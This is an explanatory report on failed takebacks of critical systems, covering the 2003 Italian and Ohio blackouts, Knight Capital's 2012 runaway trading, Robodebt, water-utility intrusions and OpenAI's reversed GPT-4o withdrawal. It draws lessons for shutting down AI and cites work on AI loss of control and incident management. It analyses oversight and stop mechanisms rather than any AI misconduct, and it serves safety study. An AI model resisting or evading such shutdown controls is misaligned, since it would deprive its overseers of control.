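# Failed attempts to regain control of critical systems, and what they imply for shutting down AI

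## What taking back control involves

A takeback is an organization's attempt to regain control of a system it depends on, using its own staff and authority. The system may be a power grid, a trading program, a computer network or an AI model. Control may have passed to the organization's own automation, a supplier, an intruder or a single employee. In San Francisco in 2008, for example, one engineer withheld the passwords to the city's network.

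Attempts to regain control matter to AI policy because some official definitions of "loss of control" over AI come close to describing a failed attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition remains unsettled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the AI literature and then how defense, aviation and nuclear power use the term, and found no definition that policymakers could apply. Those older industries do have a record of attempts to regain control,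 many of which failed, and that record is the nearest thing to evidence on what shutting down an AI system would require.

### Losing control without losing service

An owner who loses control of a system can no longer command it, but unlike in an outage, the system may keep working perfectly. On 29 December 2025, attackers in Poland damaged the remote-control units at the grid connection points of more than 30 wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a Polish computer emergency team, the farms kept generating electricity, but the company running the local grid could not communicate with the connection points or control them remotely.

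MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has two entries for this condition. *Loss of Control* (2020) covers a lasting state in which operators "cannot issue any commands even if the malicious interference has subsided". *Denial of Control* covers the temporary version, and notes that the process may still be running, though not necessarily in the state its operators want. Both entries assume an attacker, but operators can lose control without one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which a supplier or a badly designed program can take away as thoroughly as an intruder can. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In Poland, the output that everybody wanted that morning kept flowing, but the grid company had lost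 the means of changing it. Such a loss can go unnoticed until somebody needs to change something, whereas customers notice an outage within minutes.

### Five kinds of failure

A takeback has failed if nobody attempts it, if the attempt makes matters worse, if something blocks it, if it comes too late, or if it succeeds only through a payment or an outside rescue.

During the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, one step needed to regain control was never attempted and another came too late. A high-voltage line in Switzerland had shut down after a flashover to a tree, which left a neighboring line overloaded, and the Swiss coordination center, ETRANS, had to get the load reduced. The same two lines had failed together in 2000, after which France, Switzerland and Italy had agreed to alert one another by fax in such an emergency. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28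 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), issued by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, found that ETRANS neither sent the fax nor telephoned the French operator before the collapse. ETRANS did telephone Rome, but the relief it obtained took effect after the safe period for the overload had run out.

In 2012, engineers at the American trading firm Knight Capital tried to stop a flood of unintended orders but made it worse by removing the wrong software. Other attempts to regain control have been blocked, including several in the summer of 2026. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that water utilities in at least seven American states had trouble with the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Intruders had reached these controllers over the internet and changed their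 network addresses and passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor or command their own equipment. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid a ransom in 2021 to regain control of its systems while its pipeline stood idle.

One incident can involve several of these failures, and the remedies differ. When an attempt is blocked, operators need another way into the system. That would not have helped ETRANS, whose attempt came too late. Late attempts need an earlier alarm or a faster way to stop the system.

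### The steps in order

A takeback has six steps.

1. Notice the loss. Operators can lose their view of a system along with their command of it, and MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) points out that this can happen with no effect on the physical process.
2. Decide to act. Somebody with the authority has to judge that the loss is real and that interrupting the system is worth the cost.
3. Reach the controls, which may mean a console, an account, a valve or a locked room. Out-of-band access is a way to reach and command the system that does not depend on the system itself.
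4. Stop the system or correct it. A stop control, often called a kill switch, is any means of halting a system quickly; a rollback returns it to an earlier version or state.
5. Work without it. A manual fallback consists of people and procedures able to deliver the service while the system is off. According to the FBI and EPA, the harm to each water utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation.
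6. Restore it. A clean rebuild starts from copies and credentials that neither the failure nor the intruder has touched. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advises water utilities to hold a known clean copy of each controller's program in case a changed password locks them out.

When a long-term supplier is involved, taking back control also means leaving that supplier. The organization then needs an exit plan that sets out how to do this while the service continues.

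Chin and colleagues describe any working control loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention. The first two steps of taking back control correspond to sensing and decision-making, but intervention is better split in two. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI developers, distinguishes a correct command that is impeded on its way to the process from one that arrives but does not have the expected effect. The water utilities had the first problem, and better commands would not have solved it. The paper also distinguishes wrong commands given when the operator has accurate information from those given when the information is corrupted, delayed or false. Better instruments would help only in the second case.

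*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a similar order for AI incidents, adapted from the standard cycle for computer security incidents: detection, verification, containment, neutralization of the threat, and recovery. Neutralization has to come before anyone relaxes the containment, or the problem returns, as it would if a power company or a bank restored a system without removing the cause of the trouble. Gruetzemacher treats the ability to live without the system as a matter of preparation, which also affects the decision to shut down, because leaders who know that an emergency shutdown will do manageable harm are more likely to order one. An organization with no manual fallback may therefore fail to order a shutdown when it needs one.

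### The time condition

Some losses of control leave days to respond and some leave seconds. The tolerable time, T, is how long an organization can be without control before the harm becomes unacceptable or irreversible. Let n be the time it takes to notice the loss, d the time to decide, r the time to reach the controls and s the time to stop or correct the system. A takeback can succeed only if

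n + d + r + s < T

Noticing, deciding, reaching the controls and stopping the system must together take less than the tolerable time, T. Adding these times overstates the total if steps overlap, as when staff set off for the controls while managers are still deliberating. The left side does not include working by hand or restoring. A manual fallback instead increases T on the right side, because the organization can keep the service going by hand.

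American nuclear regulation has a version of this condition for fires in which operators have to work equipment by hand elsewhere in the plant while the main control room crew directs them. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007, measures time from the first indication of a fire. Diagnosis ends at T1, the action ends at T2, and T3 is the time available before the plant can no longer reach a safe shutdown state. T2 plus a margin must not exceed T3. The action includes collecting procedures and tools, going to the equipment, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. The fire may also have been growing before anyone detected it, and the first term of the general condition, n, covers that period.

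The margin allows for conditions that a drill leaves out. The NRC lists locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, failing radios and too many people in each other's way. It calls an action feasible if a crew can do it within the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do it dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three tries has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. In one illustration, an action that takes 15 minutes in a drill still prevents damage if it takes 30, though the NRC does not make doubling a general rule. It also separates reactive actions, which need a diagnosis first, from preventive ones, which the procedure requires as soon as operators have confirmed and located a fire. Deciding in advance reduces d to almost zero.

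In the Italian blackout, operators took about 20 minutes to respond to an overload that the grid could bear for about 15. The first Swiss line failed at 03:01. By UCTE's later calculation, the second line could bear its overload for about 15 minutes (T), but the operators did not know this. ETRANS, which had a single operator on shift that night, tried to reconnect the first line by hand at 03:08, failed, and telephoned Rome at 03:11. The Italian operator had cut its imports by 03:21. It had taken ten minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and reach the people with the controls, and another ten to make the correction. At 03:25 the second line sagged into a tree and failed too. Twelve seconds later Italy had lost its remaining connections to the European grid, and two and a half minutes after that its own system collapsed.

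Acting sooner would probably not have been enough, because a takeback requires the right correction as well as enough time. The second line had outlasted its calculated limit and was still in service when the relief arrived. It failed four minutes later. The relief was too small. ETRANS had asked for a cut of 300 megawatts, while the pumps at Italy's storage plants were drawing about 3,500, and the investigators considered switching off pumps the appropriate response. The same request ten minutes earlier would still have left the line overloaded.

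### Estimating the loss

The simplest estimate of what a loss of control costs is harm per minute multiplied by minutes without control:

L = h × m

It works where harm occurs at a steady rate, as when a shop that cannot take payments loses about the same sales each minute. It can also be used to calculate the harm from delay. If h is the harm per minute, an approval that takes 20 minutes adds 20 times h.

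The estimate is misleading when harm accelerates. Suppose the rate of harm doubles every ten minutes, as it might when malicious software spreads from machine to machine. After an hour, the total harm is about 15 times what it would have been at the initial rate, and just over half of it has occurred in the last ten minutes. An organization that judges urgency by its early losses will then wait too long and underestimate how much harm it could prevent with each minute it saves.

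Multiplying harm per minute (h) by time misleads in a different way when harm arrives all at once. In the Italian incident, customers suffered no harm for the first 24 minutes, so at 03:20 the multiplication would have given a loss of zero. Then nearly all of the loss became unavoidable within three minutes, and it continued after the operators had begun their recovery. Engineers had restored power to most of northern Italy before 08:00 but did not finish in Sicily until 21:40. Water systems also have a threshold. Some of the utilities attacked in 2026 lost pressure, and the FBI and EPA warn that once pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. In Poland, h was close to zero throughout because the wind and solar farms never stopped producing, yet the grid company could not have reduced their output remotely if it had needed to. In cases like these, the tolerable time is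 the number to work out, and harm per minute is little help in estimating it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Analysts can break a failed attempt to regain control into steps only if someone recorded who did what and when. The usable cases are therefore those with an official investigation, a regulator's or court's findings, or a detailed account from the company itself. This sample is skewed toward disasters, because governments open inquiries after them, while a fault that a night shift fixes in six minutes may leave only one line in a log. Documented cases can show how a step fails and which capacity was missing, but not how often attempts fail. A capacity that looks decisive because the failures lacked it may have been missing just as often in successes that nobody wrote up.

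Newer records of AI incidents have the same bias. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds that databases built from news reports capture only a fraction of the harm. They contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. A rising count may reflect more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. Legal duties to report will not soon fill the gap in the public record. The European Union's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities that have no mandate to publish them, and California's law on frontier AI covers a handful of developers and requires no public disclosure. The public record is most likely to omit cases where an organization slowly loses control to a supplier, or to a system that staff have stopped questioning.

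Companies write many of the post-mortems themselves and choose what to include. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) found that public incident reports from Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud providers, do not give detailed root causes. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that operators rarely report all their failures publicly. It compared official notices with user reports and found that, for the software platform GitHub, four of five major official incidents coincided with user reports, but many minor ones did not. Securities filings have a similar weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, but could not determine whether an incident outside a company's disclosed risks had cost the company nothing or had a cost the company did not disclose.

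Official accounts have interests behind them too. UCTE, the grid operators' own association, investigated the Italian blackout. Its committee included experts from four countries not involved in the events, but it left the question of tree cutting along the lines to the Swiss authorities, although trees had caused both lines to fail. UCTE found that the Swiss operator, ETRANS, called for relief ten minutes after the first failure, and named a lack of urgency about the overload among the main causes. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy (SFOE) said that ETRANS asked immediately and the Italian operator reacted too slowly. The logged times narrow the disagreement. They confirm the ten-minute gap, but they also show that the call came only three minutes after the last attempt to reconnect the line, and that the Italian operator took another ten minutes to deliver a reduction that was too small.

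## Noticing the loss and deciding to act

An organization can fail to regain control of a system because nobody notices the loss or because nobody decides to act. The time to notice and the time to decide are the first two terms of the time condition. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, operators in Ohio used up most of the available time without noticing that anything was wrong. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, officials had a legal warning before the scheme began and still ran it for more than four years. OpenAI, the American AI company, decided to withdraw its model GPT-4o in August 2025 but reversed the decision within days because customers objected.

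### Silent alarms in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's control-room software alerted operators by sound and on screen when a line or other important equipment left its normal state. These alarms stopped working at 14:14, almost two hours before the blackout spread. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives a minute-by-minute account. The outside organizations that called FirstEnergy included American Electric Power (AEP), which ran a neighboring grid, and MISO, the coordinator responsible for reliability in FirstEnergy's region.

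| Time | On the grid and the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls. | Nobody notices. |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects itself. | AEP calls at 14:32 to ask about it. The operators have seen nothing. |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server running the alarms fails, then its backup. | Automatic pages go to the IT staff, who do not tell the operators. |
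| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and stays out of service. | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices. |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen. | IT staff believe they have fixed the problem and do not check with the operators. |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again. The operator replies that there has been no alarm, so there is no problem. |
| 15:32 | A third major line fails. | Over the next few minutes two power plants, another FirstEnergy control center and MISO call. |
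| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 fails for good. | At 15:42 an operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing one after another. | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system. |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line fails, and the blackout begins to spread. | FirstEnergy has not declared an emergency. |

The alarm software had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements, so an operator who opened the right screen could have seen that a line was out. But no operator can watch every reading on a power grid at once, so utilities use alarms to direct attention, and an absence of alarms normally means that nothing is wrong. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its operators that the alarms had failed.

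The lack of alarms was itself a clue that something was wrong. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the operating rules, also investigated the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* notes that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed in the time the operators took to suspect a fault. Operators can notice that alarms are missing only if they know roughly how many to expect. Several of the control room's chart recorders also drew flat lines while the servers were down, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

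The calls did not correct the FirstEnergy operators' view of the grid because the operators checked each one against the same screens that had misled them. When AEP first reported the disconnected line, the operators found no record of it and let the matter drop. After the second call, AEP began to doubt its own instruments and put the reading down to a "fluke". An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times in eleven minutes, first about a voltage spike and finally to warn that the plant was close to disconnecting. By then FirstEnergy's operators accepted that something was wrong, but they thought the problem was on another company's grid. At 15:56 another coordinator told them that one of their own lines was overloaded, and they concluded that AEP "must have lost some major stuff". Nobody in the control room had put the calls together. The operators sat in separate rooms, kept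 separate handwritten logs and had no wall map of the grid that would have made a missing line obvious.

MISO should have provided a second check, but its own software for estimating the state of the grid had been out of action since 12:15. An analyst fixed the fault but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. The tool was not fully working again until two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

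FirstEnergy's only effective option left was to disconnect some customers deliberately so that the remaining lines carried less power. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon, and 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost in the blackout. Before 15:41, a cut of up to 1,000 megawatts would have been enough to keep the fourth line in service. AEP tried a milder measure, asking for a 350-megawatt reduction in power trades. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the investigators found that this one would have made little difference. The Swiss request to Italy six weeks later was also late and too small.

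It is less certain that FirstEnergy could have cut 1,500 megawatts in time. It could open few of the necessary breakers remotely, and its plan for cutting load was designed for a shortage of electricity, with crews going out to switch customers off in rotation. When an operator first recognized at 15:42 that the computers had failed, 24 minutes remained to cut the load. NERC later ordered the company to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an instruction. If the operators had been able to do that on the day, they would have had 14 minutes to decide. Otherwise, they needed to notice the alarm failure well before 15:42, which was 88 minutes after it began.

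### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) could have stopped Robodebt at any time, because it ran the scheme itself and no intruder or technical failure prevented it from doing so.

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office recorded earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. DHS divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a student caught by this method, who had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and claimed a student benefit only in the second half.

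As a hypothetical example, suppose the student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the next 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight. The student earned nothing while on the benefit, so they were entitled to the full 13 × 500 = A$6,500 and owe nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year as A$1,000 a fortnight. On that basis, the benefit should have been 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = A$350 a fortnight lower, so the department demands 13 × 350 = A$4,550. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, which many benefit recipients did not have. Around 53 percent of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one period to the next.

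Lawyers objected before the scheme started. DHS set out the idea in June 2014 in an internal minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle. That November a second department, Social Services (DSS), received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The later public inquiry found no evidence that DSS passed the advice on, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful* in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. DHS started the scheme in 2015. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. From 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS kept averaging in other cases and did not appeal the rulings, although an appeal would have produced a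 binding decision. In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and DSS did not have the advice finalised. Ministers gave way only after the government's Solicitor-General reached the same view in September 2019. That November they announced that DHS would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

The ministers responsible and the head of DHS had the authority to stop the Robodebt scheme throughout, but most of the bodies that objected to it did not. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could investigate and make recommendations. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, grouped the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

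Several things kept those in charge from using their authority. DHS had chosen to develop the scheme alone, although DSS held much of the legal knowledge. The government had already counted the expected recoveries as savings, so stopping would have left a visible gap in the budget. Nobody was obliged to respond to a draft legal advice. Some officials also concealed what they knew. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. This concealment limits what better information could have achieved. FirstEnergy's operators would probably have acted on a working alarm, but some of the people at DHS and DSS who received the warning suppressed it.

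Between 2015 and 2019 the Robodebt scheme charged welfare recipients over A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts, an average of about A$1 million a day. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement, which added A$112 million in compensation to about A$751 million in refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the court approved that second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the company financing the lawsuit was appealing over its share. In September Parliament passed a bill on the settlement payments. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* had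 described the bill as exempting about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released the model's successor, GPT-5. This was a routine product change, not a response to danger, and OpenAI had all the controls it needed to withdraw the model almost immediately. But users objected, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers.

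According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers told the company they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had grown attached to it. The company reversed its decision after customers complained, and neither account describes the model as playing any part.

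The second attempt succeeded. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did. OpenAI said it had used the intervening months to give newer models more of the qualities that users missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but they now had a closer substitute and two weeks' notice. OpenAI also kept the model available to software developers through its programming interface, so products built on GPT-4o kept working. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for organizations whose work depends on an older model.

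The first withdrawal failed because OpenAI had underestimated how much losing the model would hurt the people who relied on it. Restoring a popular product did little obvious harm in this case. A company that stopped a model because it was dangerous would probably face the same complaints, from customers who could not see the danger, and it would not have six months to prepare a substitute. The executives who ordered the stop could also cancel it, so the company has to decide in advance who may restart the system and on what evidence. Otherwise, executives will make that decision under pressure from the first wave of complaints.

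### A signal that does not share the fault

FirstEnergy's operators needed a separate warning that their alarms had failed, because without one they could take the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. *TOP-010-1*, a grid rule published by WECC, the reliability body for western North America, now requires each grid operator to have a monitor that notifies its system operators when the alarm processor fails. The monitor usually relies on a "heartbeat", a small signal that the alarm software sends at regular intervals. A separate program alerts the operators if the signal stops.

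NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor may run inside the same control system as the alarms it checks, but must not fail at the same time as them. The drafters removed the word "independent" from an earlier version of the requirement. The rule also specifies who must be notified when the alarms fail. When FirstEnergy's servers failed in 2003, they automatically paged IT staff, who did not know that the alarms had been down for 40 minutes and had no formal procedure for telling the operators. At Knight Capital in 2012, automated warning e-mails similarly went unread before the company's trading losses.

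A heartbeat can show that software is running, but not that its decisions are right. For errors of judgment, the independent signal has to come from people outside the system, such as AEP's engineers in Ohio or the tribunal members in Australia. Both groups were correct, and both had trouble getting others to listen. The Royal Commission proposed that the agency running welfare payments identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that DSS bring every significant ruling to its secretary, the department's top official. It also asked for better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and for a body with the power to audit automated decisions. An equivalent rule in a control room would require operators to check the equipment another way once two outside reports had contradicted their screens. FirstEnergy eventually sent staff to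 a substation at 15:48, and it would have gained half an hour if it had done so after AEP's second call.

### Authority and thresholds

FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority to cut off customers and, under NERC's policies, the responsibility to do so. They had never used that authority in a major emergency and had no simulator training for one. The shift supervisor finally grasped the situation at 15:45 and responded by informing a manager. The Task Force's report states in one place that reliability coordinators such as MISO had the authority to order cuts, and in another that MISO lacked clear authority to take the actions needed. Investigators could not settle the question in several months, so a MISO operator had little chance of settling it in an afternoon. NERC afterwards required MISO to review its agreements with member utilities and verify its power to direct emergency actions,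 including cuts. It also required at least five days of emergency training and drills for everyone operating the grid in real time.

Naming a person with authority helps only if that person can tell when to use it. Under the grid's existing threshold, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after the line failure at 15:05 to return its system to a state in which it could survive the loss of another line or power plant. That limit ran out at 15:35, half an hour before the blackout spread. Nobody acted on it because FirstEnergy did not know the line was out and did not routinely calculate what a further failure would do. NERC's remedy was an automatic calculation every ten minutes and an emergency plan with written criteria for identifying an emergency. Without such criteria, officials tend to wait until they are certain, as American regulators did before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

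Crossing a threshold can also trigger action automatically. Some utilities install relays that disconnect customers when the voltage falls below a set level, which leaves almost no delay for a decision. Cleveland and Akron had no such scheme, and NERC judged it highly probable that one would have confined the blackout to that area. Automatic action suits a quantity like voltage, which instruments can measure directly. It would not have worked for Robodebt, where the issue was what the law allowed. The Royal Commission instead recommended that a department have three months after receiving a draft legal advice to either get it finalized or record its reasons for not doing so. At the scheme's average rate, three months would still have produced about A$90 million in unlawful debts, a small fraction of what accumulated during the five years the advice went unresolved.

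### The cost of a needless stop

A stop that turns out to be unnecessary does real harm. Customers lose power, or the government fails to collect money that people do owe. Let p be the probability that the feared loss will happen if nobody acts, C the cost of stopping and L the loss that stopping would prevent. On average, stopping is worth it when

p × L > C, that is, when p > C / L

For Ohio, C and L can be roughly measured in megawatts disconnected. The deliberate cut would have disconnected 1,500 (C) and the blackout disconnected 61,800 (L), so cutting off customers was justified if the probability of a blackout was above about 2.4 percent. FirstEnergy could have made 40 needless cuts for every blackout it prevented and still have roughly broken even. The true threshold was probably lower, because some areas waited four days for power, while a deliberate cut might have lasted hours. But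 the calculation assumes that the cut would have worked, which the investigators could establish only by modeling the grid afterwards.

The same rule leads to a different answer for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not claim that leaving the model available was dangerous, so L was small, while the harm to some users from removing it was plainly greater than the company had expected. For Robodebt, C was low because DHS could have suspended the averaged debts and collected any genuine ones later with proper evidence. It could also have continued the rest of its debt recovery, and the November 2019 decision was a partial stop of this kind. When a system can be stopped in part, a false alarm does less harm, so a lower threshold becomes reasonable.

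Frequent false alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out. If operators cut off a city on weak evidence several times a year, managers will forbid further cuts or staff will stop believing the signal. This risk justifies improving the signal and beginning with small, reversible steps, but it does not justify demanding near-certainty when the possible loss is 40 times the cost of acting.

The operator who has to decide faces different incentives from the organization. An operator who blacks out part of Cleveland unnecessarily can be identified the same evening. If the operator waits instead, some of the blame can fall on the computers, the trees and the neighboring utilities. An operator with these incentives may wait until a blackout looks likely, well past the 2.4 percent threshold. The Task Force therefore recommended that lawmakers shield operators who cut load from lawsuits and that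 regulators state publicly that such cuts are not a sign of operator failure. The protection would cover only operators who follow approved guidelines, so someone would first have to write the threshold down.

Shortly after 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff discussed a complete restart of the control system, which the company and its supplier later determined was the only way to bring the alarms back. The operators refused for sensible reasons: the grid was already precarious, nobody knew how long the restart would take, and they would see even less until it finished. But by waiting, FirstEnergy had made stopping the system much riskier. When the second server failed at 14:54, all of the major lines that later failed were still in service.

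## Stopping a system that acts faster than people

When a system does its harm in seconds or minutes, its owner can notice a fault immediately, have full authority to act and still stop it too late. Managers at the trading firm Knight Capital saw a problem as soon as the stock market opened on 1 August 2012, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop its own software and lost more than $460 million. In May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halted trading in a collapsing market for five seconds, and prices recovered. Regulators now require trading firms to have stop controls, but these can fail when a firm needs them, and in December 2025 one caused an outage itself.

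### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight carried out about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, traces the failure back through nine years of changes to this router.

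SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which sent out child orders while a counter added up the shares traded. The counter halted the function once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

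In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg so that the flag would switch on the new code instead. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

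At about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending a group of staff e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened, either.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions but did not pass them on to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, the faulty code made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares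 that it did not own and would have to buy back.

Unlike the operators in Ohio in 2003, senior staff at Knight could see the problem. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed a large position building up in a holding account when the market opened. But PMON displayed trades only after they had happened and could not block new ones. It raised no alerts and did not show the limits that applied, and in heavy trading its reports lagged and became inaccurate. The holding account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they were coming from. One trading group at Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies when they passed set profit and loss limits, but SMARS had nothing similar.

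### How removing the new code spread the fault

Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the cause while the router went on trading, and in one attempt at a fix they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, in four steps:

1. Orders for the new program were arriving with the flag set to "yes".
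2. On the seven correct servers the flag activated the new code, and on the eighth it activated Power Peg.
3. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers. Power Peg was still present on them, and the flag now activated it there too.
4. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so orders that the seven servers would have handled correctly set off the same runaway trading as on the eighth.

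When the fault appeared on the day of the launch, Knight's technicians removed the new code. Undoing the latest change was a sensible first guess, but the change had also given the flag a new meaning, which they did not reverse. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders with the flag. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped its trading whatever the cause of the fault. The SEC does not say when the technicians removed the code, so it is unclear how much of the loss resulted from the removal.

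### What an earlier stop would have saved

The $460 million loss over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

The rate is only an average. Knight lost the money on the positions it acquired, so the total depended on their size and on the prices at which Knight could close them. A large position is usually harder to sell without pushing the price down. Suppose that positions grew steadily and the loss on each dollar of shares rose in proportion to the size of the position. The total loss would then grow with the square of the time, and a stop after five minutes would have left a loss of $460 million × (5/45)², or about $6 million. Knight's mistaken removal of the new code added to the trading later on, which also suggests that the early minutes cost less than the average. Unless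 the unwanted trades were concentrated at the start, a stop after five minutes would have saved between $409 million and $460 million.

A person would have had difficulty acting even that fast, but an automatic limit would not. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, the holding account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second. A limit that low might have been impractical if ordinary trading sometimes exceeded it, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

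### Five seconds in Chicago

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the joint investigation by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders were also selling heavily. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

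At that moment Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, paused trading in the E-mini. Many traders leave "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When there are few buyers, one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain of these sales would take the E-mini's price outside a range of six index points, Stop Logic suspends trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction that begins each trading day.

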